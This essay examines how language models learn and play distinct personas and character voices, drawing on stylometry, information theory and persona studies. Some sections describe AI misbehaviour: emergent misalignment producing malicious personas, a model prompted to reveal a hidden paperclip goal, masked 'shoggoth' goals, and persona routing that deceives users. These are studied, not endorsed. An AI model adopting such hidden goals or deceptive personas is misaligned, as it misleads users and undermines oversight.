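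None of this shows how much voice contributes to the 94.5%. ModernBERT's input includes both the quoted words and the surrounding text, so it could use a character's favourite expression to identify the speaker when the context is ambiguous. This is most likely with implicit quotations. But even there, if the characters take turns speaking, as in *Friends*, a single "said Elizabeth" can be enough to identify the speakers for a whole page.

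Michel and colleagues also examined ModernBERT before they trained it to attribute quotations. Its vectors already linked different mentions of the same character, such as a name and a later "she", even when they were far apart. But the vectors for two quotations by the same speaker were hardly more alike than those for quotations by different speakers. Pretraining seems to have taught the model more about who a pronoun refers to than about who is talking. However, the researchers represented each quotation only by its first and last tokens, so they could have missed information about voice elsewhere in the model.

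## How pretraining could teach a model distinct personas

ModernBERT's vectors barely linked two quotations by the same speaker, but many researchers say larger language models can play a huge range of characters. Several later studies build on the version of this view that Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a model learns to simulate many personas during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant persona. The personas come from whoever appears in the training text, including real people, fictional characters, and real or invented AI systems.

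Their first example is a short story that a base model, one with no post-training, helped to complete. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing he wants it himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that completing this story requires modelling what David wants, what Linda believes, and what the story's implied author intends. Neither character speaks in the passage, so the example is about motives and doesn't test character voice.

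### The claim and where it came from

Marks and colleagues describe pretraining as producing a probability distribution over personas. It includes competing hypotheses about the assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is evidence that adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted the trained reply and reduces the weight of the others. Post-training still leaves a distribution, so the conversation can shift the persona further. To predict what an AI assistant will do, Marks and colleagues recommend asking what the assistant character would do.

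They allow for exceptions. Post-training can teach skills that no persona in the training text had, such as the syntax for operating a software tool. A model can also fall out of character or simulate the assistant badly. They also leave open whether the persona explains everything the system does.

They don't claim the idea is original. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared models such as GPT-3 to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens without favouring any outcome. In janus's terms, the model is a simulator and the characters it produces are simulacra. janus objected to describing the model as an agent that wants to play roles, because there was no evidence of a player behind the roles. But janus also wrote that fictional characters are "implicitly puppeteered by a virtual author", whose intentions can differ from the characters' own.

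Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, prefer to describe the model as role-playing, but stress that it doesn't settle on one role in advance. They compare it to a chatbot that plays Twenty Questions without choosing an object at the start. If the user asks it to regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Similarly, many characters fit the beginning of a conversation, and each turn narrows the range. They conclude that the base model has no authentic voice of its own behind the roles.

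### How good the evidence is

Marks and colleagues rely most on cases where narrow training has broad effects. Models trained to slip security flaws into code sometimes expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations, a result known as emergent misalignment. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that there were 38 American states. In both cases, they argue, training made a certain kind of person more probable. When the user's request explicitly asked for insecure code, the same training did not make the model broadly malicious, presumably because the model was only doing what the user asked.

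A commenter on the forum version, *the persona selection model*, objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a lack of malice after training could also have counted as support for the theory. A co-author replied that the flaws in the training data looked deliberate, and that what matters is whether malice increases compared with the original model. The commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to dismiss.

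The reply is right about the direction of the change, but the size is hard to reconcile with any literal reading of training as Bayesian evidence. Suppose one programmer in a thousand is malicious, and malicious programmers are 20 times as likely to produce such code. One example would raise the probability of malice from 0.1% to 2%, and three independent examples would raise it to 89%. Yet according to the author's reply, broadly malicious behaviour remains quite rare in these models, even after much more training. Either another hypothesis, such as a careless or sarcastic programmer, fits the data about as well, or training updates the model much less than Bayes' rule would. Predicting the size of the change before the experiment would test the theory better than explaining it afterwards.

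Assistants' behaviour provides some weaker evidence. Claude models write about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans like sugar, and one running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Post-training gives no obvious reason to mention paperclips, so the idea probably came from the pretraining text. But the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, so this shows only that the model can produce this stock villain, not that the assistant normally resembles it.

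Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared this activity before and after the narrow training and found several features associated with misaligned personas. Of these, a "toxic persona" feature most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect emotion from the internal activity of base models as well as post-trained ones. Measurements of an "Assistant Axis" in models' activity provide similar evidence.

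This evidence suggests that post-training reuses much of what pretraining taught. It is weaker evidence that the reused parts are organised as whole personas, because a model could represent anger or dishonesty without storing any particular angry or dishonest person. Marks and colleagues also warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

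Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that doesn't look like any plausible person's. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, then answered that it was incorrect, then reversed itself. The researchers guess that the model was trying and failing to combine contradictory beliefs about the assistant, like an actor given inconsistent stage directions. That explanation is plausible for the arithmetic case, but if every inhuman result counts as a failed attempt at a human-like character, it is hard to say what observation would count against the theory.

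### Does anything besides the persona have goals?

Even if the assistant is a simulated character, its persona may not be the only source of goals in the system. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask, has its own goals, and could drop the mask. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the assistant character, and only the assistant has goals.

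The router view falls between them and holds that post-training teaches the model a simple mechanism for choosing among personas. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate Alice, who knows about them and lies. Or it might simulate Alice on other subjects and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever those Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither persona lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked. Studying the personas one at a time would therefore miss the deception.

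Another persona may also be behind the assistant. An actor with its own aims could distort the assistant while playing it. Or the model might be simulating an author whose story requires a helpful assistant to become corrupt, even if the assistant doesn't plan to. This is the arrangement janus described for fictional characters.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss. Heads meant the assistant had to solve a dice problem, which it prefers, and tails meant it had to write a program for causing mass harm, which it strongly prefers to avoid. The message stopped just before the result of the toss, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

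The post-trained model was therefore no longer a neutral predictor of what users write, since the assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own turns. The model itself may have acquired those preferences, it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the assistant prefers, or the assistant's traits may have carried over to the simulated user. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Marks and colleagues don't think their other observations do either.

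They give a reason to expect the persona to account for most goal-directed behaviour. A pretrained model can already simulate people pursuing goals, and nearly all post-training for assistants consists of dialogues whose replies a helpful person could plausibly have written. Adapting an existing ability should be easier than building a new one. Much longer post-training, or training on tasks unlike anything people write about, could weaken this argument. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing, without human examples, acquired goal-directed behaviour with no persona to adapt.

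### Why knowing the speaker helps

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which tests adding a chosen persona from the start of pretraining, argues that because a persona persists across a speaker's documents, a model that infers it can predict the speaker's text more accurately. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, so it should produce personas.

For fiction, the prediction has to allow for both an author and a character. If w is the next token, a is a possible author and k is a possible character, then:

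P(w | context) = Σ P(w | a, k, context) × P(a, k | context)

The sum runs over every possible pair of author and character. The last factor is the probability that this pair is responsible for the words, given the text so far. The factor before it is the probability that this character, written by this author, continues with w. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of formula for conversation, but integrates over a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals instead of summing over authors and characters.

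The views about goals correspond to different parts of this formula, though Marks and colleagues don't put it this way. In the operating system view, the character k has the goals. In the actor and author views, something like a has goals too. A router changes who is speaking, so it acts on the probabilities P(a, k | context). No part of the formula corresponds to a shoggoth.

The invented Captain and Widow show how the calculation works for two speakers by the same author. The Captain's rates for "the", "I" and "but" were 2.2%, 5.0% and 1.0%, and the Widow's were 3.8%, 3.5% and 0.7%. Suppose a model reads a speech without a name and initially considers them equally likely to be speaking. Bayes' rule updates the odds after each word:

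new odds = old odds × P(word | Captain) / P(word | Widow)

Each "I" multiplies the odds that the speaker is the Captain by 5.0 / 3.5, or 1.43, and each "but" does the same. Each "the" multiplies them by 0.58. Both speakers use all other words, taken together, at almost the same rate, so each one multiplies the odds by 0.998.

If the first 100 words include five uses of "I", one of "but" and two of "the", the odds that the Captain is speaking are about 2.3 to 1, a probability of 70%. After five such speeches by the same person, the odds are 69 to 1 and the probability is almost 99%. The predicted rate of "I" rises from 4.25%, the average of the two speakers' rates, to 4.55% after the first speech and 4.98% after the fifth. No single word identifies the Captain, and a ten-word line typically moves the probability only from 50% to 52%, which is why single lines are so hard to attribute by wording.

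Knowing the speaker also improves the prediction of each word only slightly. On these three words, a predictor that always uses the average of the two speakers loses about 0.0027 bits per word compared with one that knows who is speaking. A bit is the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. The loss adds up to 27 bits after 10,000 words. A predictor that starts with equal odds and updates them by Bayes' rule loses at most one bit in total, because it lacks only the answer to one yes-or-no question. With a million equally likely speakers, it would lose at most 20 bits. Working out who is speaking therefore helps in long texts, even if the voices differ only slightly.

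Several studies support parts of this argument. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) showed that models trained on a mixture of hidden sources can learn from examples in a prompt by implicitly inferring which source the text comes from. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) analysed sequences in which the source stays the same throughout, such as repeated tosses of one of many biased coins. With a great many coins, doubling the number of tosses roughly halves the excess uncertainty. Identifying one speaker among millions should likewise be quick at first and then slow down, though people change much more than coins do.

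Real words are not independent either. Someone who has just said "I" is probably talking about themselves and likely to say it again, so the second "I" reveals less about the speaker than the first. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same odds calculation to personas that a model infers from examples, but assumes that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. In the Captain's case, five speeches would then leave more doubt than odds of 69 to 1 suggest.

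Post-trained models show some sign of this process internally. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gave a model a growing list of statements that a persona would make about itself. It measured how far the model's internal state had moved towards the average state for that persona, on a scale where 1 is a complete match. The final score averaged 0.96 across three personas. But first-person statements often describe the speaker's opinions and character outright, so they are far stronger evidence than the frequency of "but". The experiment shows that a model can accumulate evidence about a persona, but it doesn't show that a model does so from a character's voice.

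### What a speech tag provides

The speaker's name often appears in the training text, so the model doesn't need to infer the speaker from wording. Scripts of plays give the speaker's name before each speech, web forums may show a username before each post, and narrators in novels name the speakers of many quotations.

*R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's behaviour into selecting a persona for the situation and realising it in the text. The paper doesn't assume that separate parts of the model do the two jobs, but the distinction is useful for dialogue. Once the Captain's name appears, P(a, k | context) is close to 1 for him, so the persona has been selected. To predict his next words, the model must also have learned how he talks. If he talks just like the Widow, his name will help the model predict the plot but not the style.

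Novelists also often put the tag after the words, as in "replied Elizabeth". A model that reads from left to right must then predict Elizabeth's line before seeing her name. After "replied", it must predict the name too, and a wrong guess raises its training loss. The tag works like the labels that researchers add by hand to train quotation attribution programs. Pretraining should therefore directly train a model to work out who is talking, though the model can often do this from turn-taking and plot without using voice. This is an inference from how pretraining works and not a result from an experiment on novels.

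### How much the author tells, and how much the character adds

Burrows and Craig found that the differences between authors outweighed those between characters. Information theory can say what this would mean for a learner. If T is a piece of text, A its author and K the character speaking, the chain rule is:

I(T; A, K) = I(T; A) + I(T; K | A)

I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side is the information that the author and character together give about the text. The right side splits this into the information the author gives alone and the information the character adds once the author is known. Authorial style dominates if I(T; A) is larger than I(T; K | A).

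In an invented example, one author's two characters say "I" at rates of 5% and 4%, and another author's two say it at 3% and 2%. If all four speak equally often, knowing the author reduces uncertainty about whether the next word is "I" by about 0.0022 bits per word. Knowing the character as well reduces it by another 0.0006 bits. The author accounts for 79% of the total reduction, so a model with little capacity to spare would do best to learn the authors first, but learning the characters too would still improve its predictions.

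The balance between author and character also changes as the model reads. All the dialogue in a novel normally has the same author, so after fifty pages a good predictor has little left to learn about the author's habits, but it still has to identify the speaker each time the speaker changes. In the formula, conditioning on the context reduces the author's term to almost nothing, while the character's term can stay large. Averaged over all text, the author may therefore matter far more, even though character is the more useful distinction at most points within a long novel.

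The division depends on what counts as a character. If K means an individual such as Lydia Bennet, K also identifies the author, Jane Austen. If K means a type of role, such as a schemer or a lover, many playwrights have written it, and the type may predict some words better than the author. Craig and Greatley-Hirsch's closest pairs of characters included schemers by different playwrights, so learning types of role that cut across authors could be useful to a model.

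### Three things a model could learn

The formulas show what would help prediction, but not what a particular model learns. It might learn authors and treat their characters as variations. Lydia would then be Austen's style with temporary adjustments for youth and excitement, which the model works out again in each scene. It might instead learn Lydia, Mr Collins and a forum user as separate individuals, and make no use of the fact that Austen wrote the first two. Or it might learn characters nested within authors, applying what it knows about Austen to all her characters and adding what is particular to Lydia.

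These possibilities would lead to different results in an experiment that nobody appears to have run on fiction. Researchers would mask the names in novels published after a model's training ended, show the model a passage of one character's dialogue, and measure how much the passage improved the model's predictions of other dialogue.

| What the model has learned | Same character, new scene | Another character by the same author | Similar character by another author |
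|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, with characters as variations | Large gain | About the same gain | Small gain |
| All speakers alike | Large gain | Small gain | About the same small gain |
| Characters nested within authors | Largest gain | Medium gain | Smallest gain |

The two characters by the same author should come from different books. Otherwise a shared plot, rather than the shared author, could produce the gain in the table. The scenes would also need different subjects and listeners.

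The literary measurements suggest that characters' voices are nested within their author's style. The epistolary novels Hoover studied grouped by author and then, within each author, by letter writer. An ideal learner would use both levels, but an actual model may not. ModernBERT's vectors are weak evidence that a model can become good at predicting text without representing speakers very clearly.

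Artificial data would allow a cleaner test. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) compares transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, with Bayesian predictors on sequences whose possible sources the researchers fully specified. If some of those sources were groups of similar sub-sources, like an author's cast, the comparison could show whether a transformer uses both the group and the sub-source. Varying how different the sub-sources are could also show how weak a character's voice can be before the model stops learning it.

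What a model learns may also depend on the kind of text. Austen's novels and much writing about them are probably in the training data, so a model has plenty of opportunity to learn both her style and Lydia's. An anonymous forum user who wrote three posts has no other characters by the same author to share a style with. When people write as themselves, the author and speaker are the same person, so the character's term in the chain rule is zero.

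### Two objections to reasoning from fiction

That case matters because much of the training text comes from people speaking for themselves. Shanahan and colleagues list biographies, interview transcripts and newspaper articles alongside novels and screenplays. Training text also includes forum posts. A model could learn many distinct personas from people speaking for themselves, even if each novelist's characters all sounded alike. Limits on novelists' skill would then limit only the personas the model learned from novels.

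Kang and colleagues tested base models and their post-trained versions on real conversations from Reddit, chats between people and AI systems, and dialogues about practical tasks. Base models predicted people's replies about as well as their own. Post-trained models predicted their own text very well, but people's text much less well. Base models therefore seem to reflect the variety of ordinary human language better.

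This is good evidence of variety, but it doesn't show that the variety comes from distinct personas. A model could match the overall mix of cheerful and grumpy replies while making the same speaker cheerful in one turn and grumpy in the next for no reason. Kang and colleagues argue that a short sample of someone's conversation is enough to "bind" a base model to that person. The strictest test would be whether the model predicts that person's later replies better than it predicts someone else's in the same situation.

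Fiction may still matter more than its share of the training text suggests. It shows private thoughts, which people rarely post, and until recently most of the talking machines people wrote about were fictional. Marks and colleagues worry that HAL 9000 and the Terminator are bad role models for an assistant, and recommend adding stories about admirable AI to the training data. HAL's actions matter more to this concern than whether his sentences differ from the astronauts'.

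The other objection is that a persona consists of values and actions as well as wording. Minder and colleagues allow a single persona to write formally at work and casually to friends, as long as its values are consistent. Someone counting function words could easily conclude that the two styles belonged to different people. They could also mistake two people with opposite values for one, much as Delta confused Prince Andrei with Pierre. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the evidence for a malicious persona was code, which has no character voice in the literary sense.

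Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Persona Unlearning* that a persona can change a model's judgement, recommendations, refusals and actions, as well as its tone and wording. They tried to remove an impolite persona from Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. One standard method for making models forget specific texts made the model partly forget the original impolite answers, reducing the share of their tokens it predicted correctly from 97.9% to 80.0%. But the model remained almost as rude as before, with its score rising only from 5.3 to 8.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the persona is gone.

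Rudeness is an awkward example for separating a persona from its wording, because people are often rude through their choice of words. The result does show that a persona can persist when the exact text changes. A better example would be a persona that is polite in every sentence but gives dishonest advice.

People's values must leave traces in what they write, since a model has nothing else to learn them from. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier identified which of 43 assigned personas had written a text 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance, though it could use subject matter as well as style. Counts of function words exclude most traces of values by design. If two characters use function words at nearly the same rates, a model gains little by learning separate styles for them, but it may gain a lot by learning that one keeps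 promises and the other breaks them.

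## Language models given personas: how much of the model's own style remains

A language model playing an assigned persona is like an author writing a character. Its personas may differ from one another in wording but still share habits that show which model wrote them.

Language models have their own writing habits even without a persona. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, compared texts that six current models wrote from the same prompts on societal topics and found that each model had its own linguistic profile. The models' rates of contractions such as "don't" ranged from about 1,200 to over 30,000 per million words.

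### Five models playing the same characters

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* tested whether such habits persist when models play personas on a simulated social network. The personas came from Moltbook, a real social network whose users are AI agents. Each agent's prompt contained a persona's name, short biography and up to five of its earlier posts. One persona was an analyst of the "agent economy" with a passion for visibility strategies.

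The researchers rotated the personas among five models, so the same persona posted through different models at different times. This is a much larger version of Craig's test on *Henry VIII*, in which two playwrights wrote lines for the same characters. The simulations produced 145,090 posts and comments. One classifier predicted which model wrote each text and another predicted which persona it was written as, using words, pairs of words, and sequences of three to five text characters.

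| Model | Model identified | Model identified, unfamiliar personas | Persona identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 94% | 50.8% |
| Magistral-Small | 88% | 85% | 42.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98% | 97% | 33.6% |
| GLM-4-32B | 85% | 84% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 87% | 22.3% |
| All five | 92% | 90% | 32.6% |

Random guessing would identify the right model about 20% of the time and the right persona 2.3% of the time. The third column gives results for personas the classifier never saw in training. Accuracy was barely lower for these, so a model's habits carry over to new personas much as an author's habits carry over to new books. In plays, by contrast, mixing characters by several playwrights made single lines only slightly easier to attribute.

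Gemma was one of the two easiest models to recognise, and its personas were also the easiest to tell apart. A model with a strong style of its own can therefore still write distinguishable characters.

The researchers also averaged all the texts for each combination of model and persona. For 92% of combinations, the most similar other combination had the same model and a different persona. This test favours matches by model, because if every model played all 43 personas, each combination would have 42 others with the same model but only four with the same persona. Comparing the average similarity of pairs that share a model with that of pairs that share a persona would remove that advantage.

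### Why 92% and 33% aren't comparable

The two accuracies can't be fairly compared to judge whether the model or the persona matters more, because the model classifier chose among five answers and the persona classifier among 43. The model classifier's accuracy was nearly three times as high, but the persona classifier did 14 times as well as guessing, and the model classifier only 4.6 times. Comparing each accuracy with chance is no fairer, because a classifier with five options can't do more than five times as well as guessing.

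It is more useful to estimate how often the persona classifier would be right if it had only five personas to choose from. Suppose it gives every persona a score, and the right persona's score is on average d standard deviations above each of the others. If the scores vary independently along normal curves, its accuracy with K personas is:

accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d) × Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

Here φ(x − d) is the probability density of the right persona's score at x, and Φ(x)^(K−1) is the probability that all K−1 wrong personas score lower. With 43 personas, an accuracy of 32.6% corresponds to a d of about 1.7. With five personas, the same d gives an accuracy of about 70%.

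So the fairer comparison is 92% against roughly 70%. The model is still easier to identify than the persona, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw figures. The 70% is a rough estimate because some personas are more distinct than others. Personas also needed only 25 texts each to be included, and if a few had far more than the rest, always guessing the most frequent persona would be right more than 2.3% of the time.

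### Voice or subject matter

Much of the persona classifier's success probably comes from what the personas talk about. Its word list left out very common English words, so it could detect function words only through character sequences. The prompts also gave the agent each persona's interests and earlier posts whose phrases it could reuse.

Models also tend to write about particular subjects. The phrases most typical of gpt-oss included "merkle root" and "audit trail", which are terms from cryptography and record-keeping. Some phrases typical of other models are more clearly matters of style, such as GLM-4's "resonates deeply" and Gemma's "stop trying".

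To separate the model's influence from the persona's, the researchers combined each agent's posts into one sample and tried several ways of representing it. A classifier using words and word pairs identified the model 80% of the time and the persona 73%. With StyleDistance, which represents texts by style and is meant to ignore content, it identified the model 76% of the time but the persona only 22%. The researchers take this to mean that style identifies the model and topics identify the persona.

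That is probably right for most of the difference, but 22% is almost ten times chance, so some persona style may remain. StyleDistance may also be better at detecting differences between models than differences between characters. A similar style model had done poorly on novels, apparently because it responded mainly to punctuation and spelling. The Moltbook personas are also an unusual test, because AI agents wrote the original posts and may not have had very distinct voices to imitate.

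In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) controlled for subject matter by giving every persona the same tasks. Language models played eight kinds of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, in conversations with five customer-service bots. The researchers compared the customers' messages by sequences of two to four text characters and used AUC to score how well this comparison matched conversations by the same persona.

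When the prompt described the persona's traits and motives and gave example phrases, the AUC ranged from 40% to 57%. A second prompt specified how often the persona should hedge, apologise, ask questions or write in capitals. This raised the AUC by about 10 to 19 points for six of the ten models tested. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 67%, while the Gemini models and Gemma hardly changed.

These scores understate the differences between personas. Each persona did each of five tasks once per bot, so two conversations by the same persona always concern different tasks, while a fifth of the pairs with different personas share a task and much of its vocabulary. If personas made no difference and conversations about the same task were always more alike than conversations about different tasks, the AUC would be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42% and 41% with the two prompts, so its personas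 made almost no measurable difference. GPT-4o mini scored 48% with the descriptive prompt, so its personas could have made a small difference.

The assistant's usual manner seems to be a large part of the obstacle. The second prompt also listed things the customer must and must not do, including rules against behaving like an assistant. For GPT-5 mini, specifying the rates alone raised the AUC from 45% to 52%, and adding the list raised it to 65%. About two thirds of the gain came from the list, though it also turned some of the style features into direct commands.

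Personas with conspicuous habits were the easiest to tell apart, as dialect speakers were in plays. Those defined mainly by lacking such habits, like the tech-savvy expert, were identified at close to chance rates. Konnelly and colleagues also found that the models could follow the instructions without sounding natural, for instance by regularly starting sentences with "um".

### Before and after post-training

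All five models in the social network had been through post-training, so that experiment can't show whether post-training made their own styles harder to suppress. Kang and colleagues, who compared base models with their post-trained versions, also had each version write the next human message in a conversation eight times. These are the results for 1,024 Reddit conversations, with the base model's score first and the post-trained model's second:

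| Model | Perplexity on people's replies | MAUVE | Effective number of different replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 0.97 → 0.90 | 6.2 → 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 0.97 → 0.69 | 6.4 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 0.97 → 0.77 | 6.4 → 4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 0.96 → 0.78 | 6.3 → 3.3 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. MAUVE compares the distribution of the model's replies with that of people's replies, and a score of 1 means the two are indistinguishable. The last column counts how many of the eight replies differ in meaning, after allowing for partial similarity.

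Every post-trained model did worse than its base version on all three measures, but the size of the loss varied widely, and Mistral lost little. Qwen3's jump in perplexity may come partly from format, because its post-trained version normally reasons before answering and might give a low probability to any text that starts with the reply. On conversations about bookings and tourist information, however, the post-trained Qwen2.5-14B came slightly closer to people's replies than its base version, with a MAUVE of 0.75 against 0.71.

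Post-trained models playing a customer still behave like an assistant trying to finish the task. In one trip-planning example, the other speaker opens by asking how the user is. The real person replies that they are all right, and the base model gives much the same answer. The post-trained model replies that it is good, then asks for recommendations that are "COVID friendly" and have outdoor seating. Post-trained models mentioned an average of 2.8 to 6.6 of their assigned preferences per message, compared with about 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

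Kang and colleagues describe pretrained models as mixtures of personas, and conclude from this that post-training removes a model's flexibility to "bind" to a personality that fits the context. Their experiments support only the weaker claim that post-trained models write less like people in general and vary their replies less. A model that binds well might also vary its eight replies less, because it has identified the speaker exactly. If post-training removes binding, replacing the user's earlier comments with someone else's should worsen the base model's predictions much more than the post-trained model's.

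Other evidence suggests that post-trained models readily pick up a style from context. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studied conversations that one model took over from another. The new model's replies shifted towards the earlier model's style, multiplying a classifier's odds in favour of the earlier model by about 680 (a shift of 6.52 in log-odds). When the researchers rewrote the conversation so far in a third model's style, the replies shifted towards that style instead, and the odds in favour of the third model rose about sevenfold.

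Imitating another assistant is probably easier than imitating a stranger on Reddit, since assistants already write alike. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training gives a model one voice in every context. It also suggests that examples of a style may change a model's writing more than a description does. However, the Moltbook agents had examples in their prompts and were still easy to trace to their models.

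### Training models to play roles

Some developers train models further for role-play. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested whether this makes personas more distinct. They gave eight models 1,144 personas, each defined by 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and had every persona write three self-introductions. They then calculated an intraclass correlation for seven linguistic features:

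ICC = variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance within a persona)

The ICC approaches 1 when a persona's three introductions are alike and differ from other personas', and is near 0 when the differences between personas are no larger than chance would produce.

The four general-purpose models scored between 0.33 and 0.51, and the four role-play models between 0.17 and 0.28. Training on literary characters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.33 to 0.28. Similar training lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 0.34 to 0.23, and a model that had also gone through reinforcement learning scored 0.22. Training these models to play fictional characters therefore didn't make their personas more recognisable.

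Role-play training didn't necessarily make the personas more alike, though. It may have taught the models to introduce the same person in more varied ways, which would also lower the ICC. If the variance between personas stays at 1 while the variance within each persona rises from 2 to 3, the ICC falls from 0.33 to 0.25. Reporting the two variances separately would settle this, and scoring introductions by real people would show what ICC to expect from humans.

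How much these models' answers varied could also depend on the task. The Llama model trained on literary characters gave the neutral answer to 83.7% of the items on a personality questionnaire, but it used a wider range of answers than any other model when judging moral dilemmas. A persona's wording, self-description and moral judgements can evidently vary separately, so a score for one is a poor predictor of the others.

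Training or prompting aimed at style may work better. *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025) fine-tuned models to write sentences in the style of novelists such as Dickens, Austen and Twain. A detector trained on genuine sentences found the novelists' distinctive patterns in the generated ones. This shows that a model can learn recognisable features of a style, which is easier than writing a whole cast of characters in it. *Test-Time-Matching* (2025) describes a method for playing known characters that handles linguistic style separately from personality and memory, and uses style transfer to adapt the wording to the character. It reports more accurate imitation of the character's style, which suggests that knowing a character's personality and history isn't enough to reproduce how they talk.

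### Casts written by a model

The closest parallel to a novel or play is a work in which one model writes all the characters. In *TalkMatrix*, Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B write Japanese dialogue for board games. Each game had six characters, who might include Zhang Fei, a brave warrior, and Zhuge Liang, a brilliant strategist. The model wrote 16 candidate lines for each character in each of the same six situations, such as winning or falling behind, and the researchers compared ways of choosing among them.

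Another language model rated the complete sets of lines from 0 to 10. Sets chosen at random averaged 5.46. Choosing each line by how well it fitted its character's profile raised the average by only 0.02 points. Choosing all 36 lines together, with a measure that also rewarded differences between characters and between situations, raised it by 0.98. Choosing lines one situation at a time raised it by 0.86, and one character at a time by 0.14.

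Comparing characters in the same situation therefore seems to matter most, which makes sense if a voice is how a character's speech differs from the rest of the cast's. A line that suits the warrior can also suit three other characters, and a model that writes each line separately cannot detect the overlap.

The ratings deserve some caution. The judge used a reference set described as professional as its standard for a score of 5, yet it rated even the random selections higher. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested whether language models can recognise speakers in dialogue from novels, scripts and videos, which a judge of character voices ought to be able to do. Konnelly and colleagues report that the best model was right about 69% of the time, compared with 91% for people. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary dialogue, because the benchmark kept only cases in which a strong model had little confidence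 in the right answer.

Studies of scripts disagree about how well models handle characters. In *CML-Bench*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2025) gave seven models summaries of segments from 100 highly rated films and compared the scripts the models wrote with the originals. With ordinary prompts, the models' scripts scored below the human ones on character consistency, a group of measures that includes one for whether each character speaks consistently and differently from the others. Detailed instructions about dialogue and plot improved the models' results.

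*DramaBench* (2025) reports more favourable results. Its models continued existing scripts, and on average 84.1% of the dialogue was in character and 0.97% was out of character. But dialogue can be in character without sounding distinct. Zheng and colleagues also set a higher standard by using acclaimed films. Their measure of distinctness is weak in one respect, because it compares a language model's analyses of how the characters talk rather than the characters' words.

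*Collaborative Storytelling and LLM* (2025) compared model-generated role-playing sessions with transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays *Dungeons & Dragons*. In the human sessions, the game master's language was more like that of books, while the players' characters spoke more like people in conversation. The generated sessions mixed features of written and spoken language less regularly. However, the model wrote every part itself, whereas different people normally speak for the game master and the players' characters. A session written by one novelist would be a fairer comparison.

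None of these studies measures model-written casts the way researchers have measured human-written ones. The energy distance that Šeļa and colleagues used on 3,301 stage characters requires no judge and no training, so it would work equally well on plays by a language model. Researchers could give several models and several playwrights the same plots and casts, with at least 2,000 words per part, and compare how far apart each writer's characters are. They could also check whether a model's characters are closer to one another than to the same characters written by another model.

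## The Assistant Axis: personas measured inside a model

Counting words shows only how personas differ in writing. Researchers can also compare personas inside a model, using the numbers it computes while it reads and writes.

### Traits as directions

For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer to predict the next token. In Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized open model, the list has 5,120 numbers and goes through 48 layers. These numbers mark a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map.

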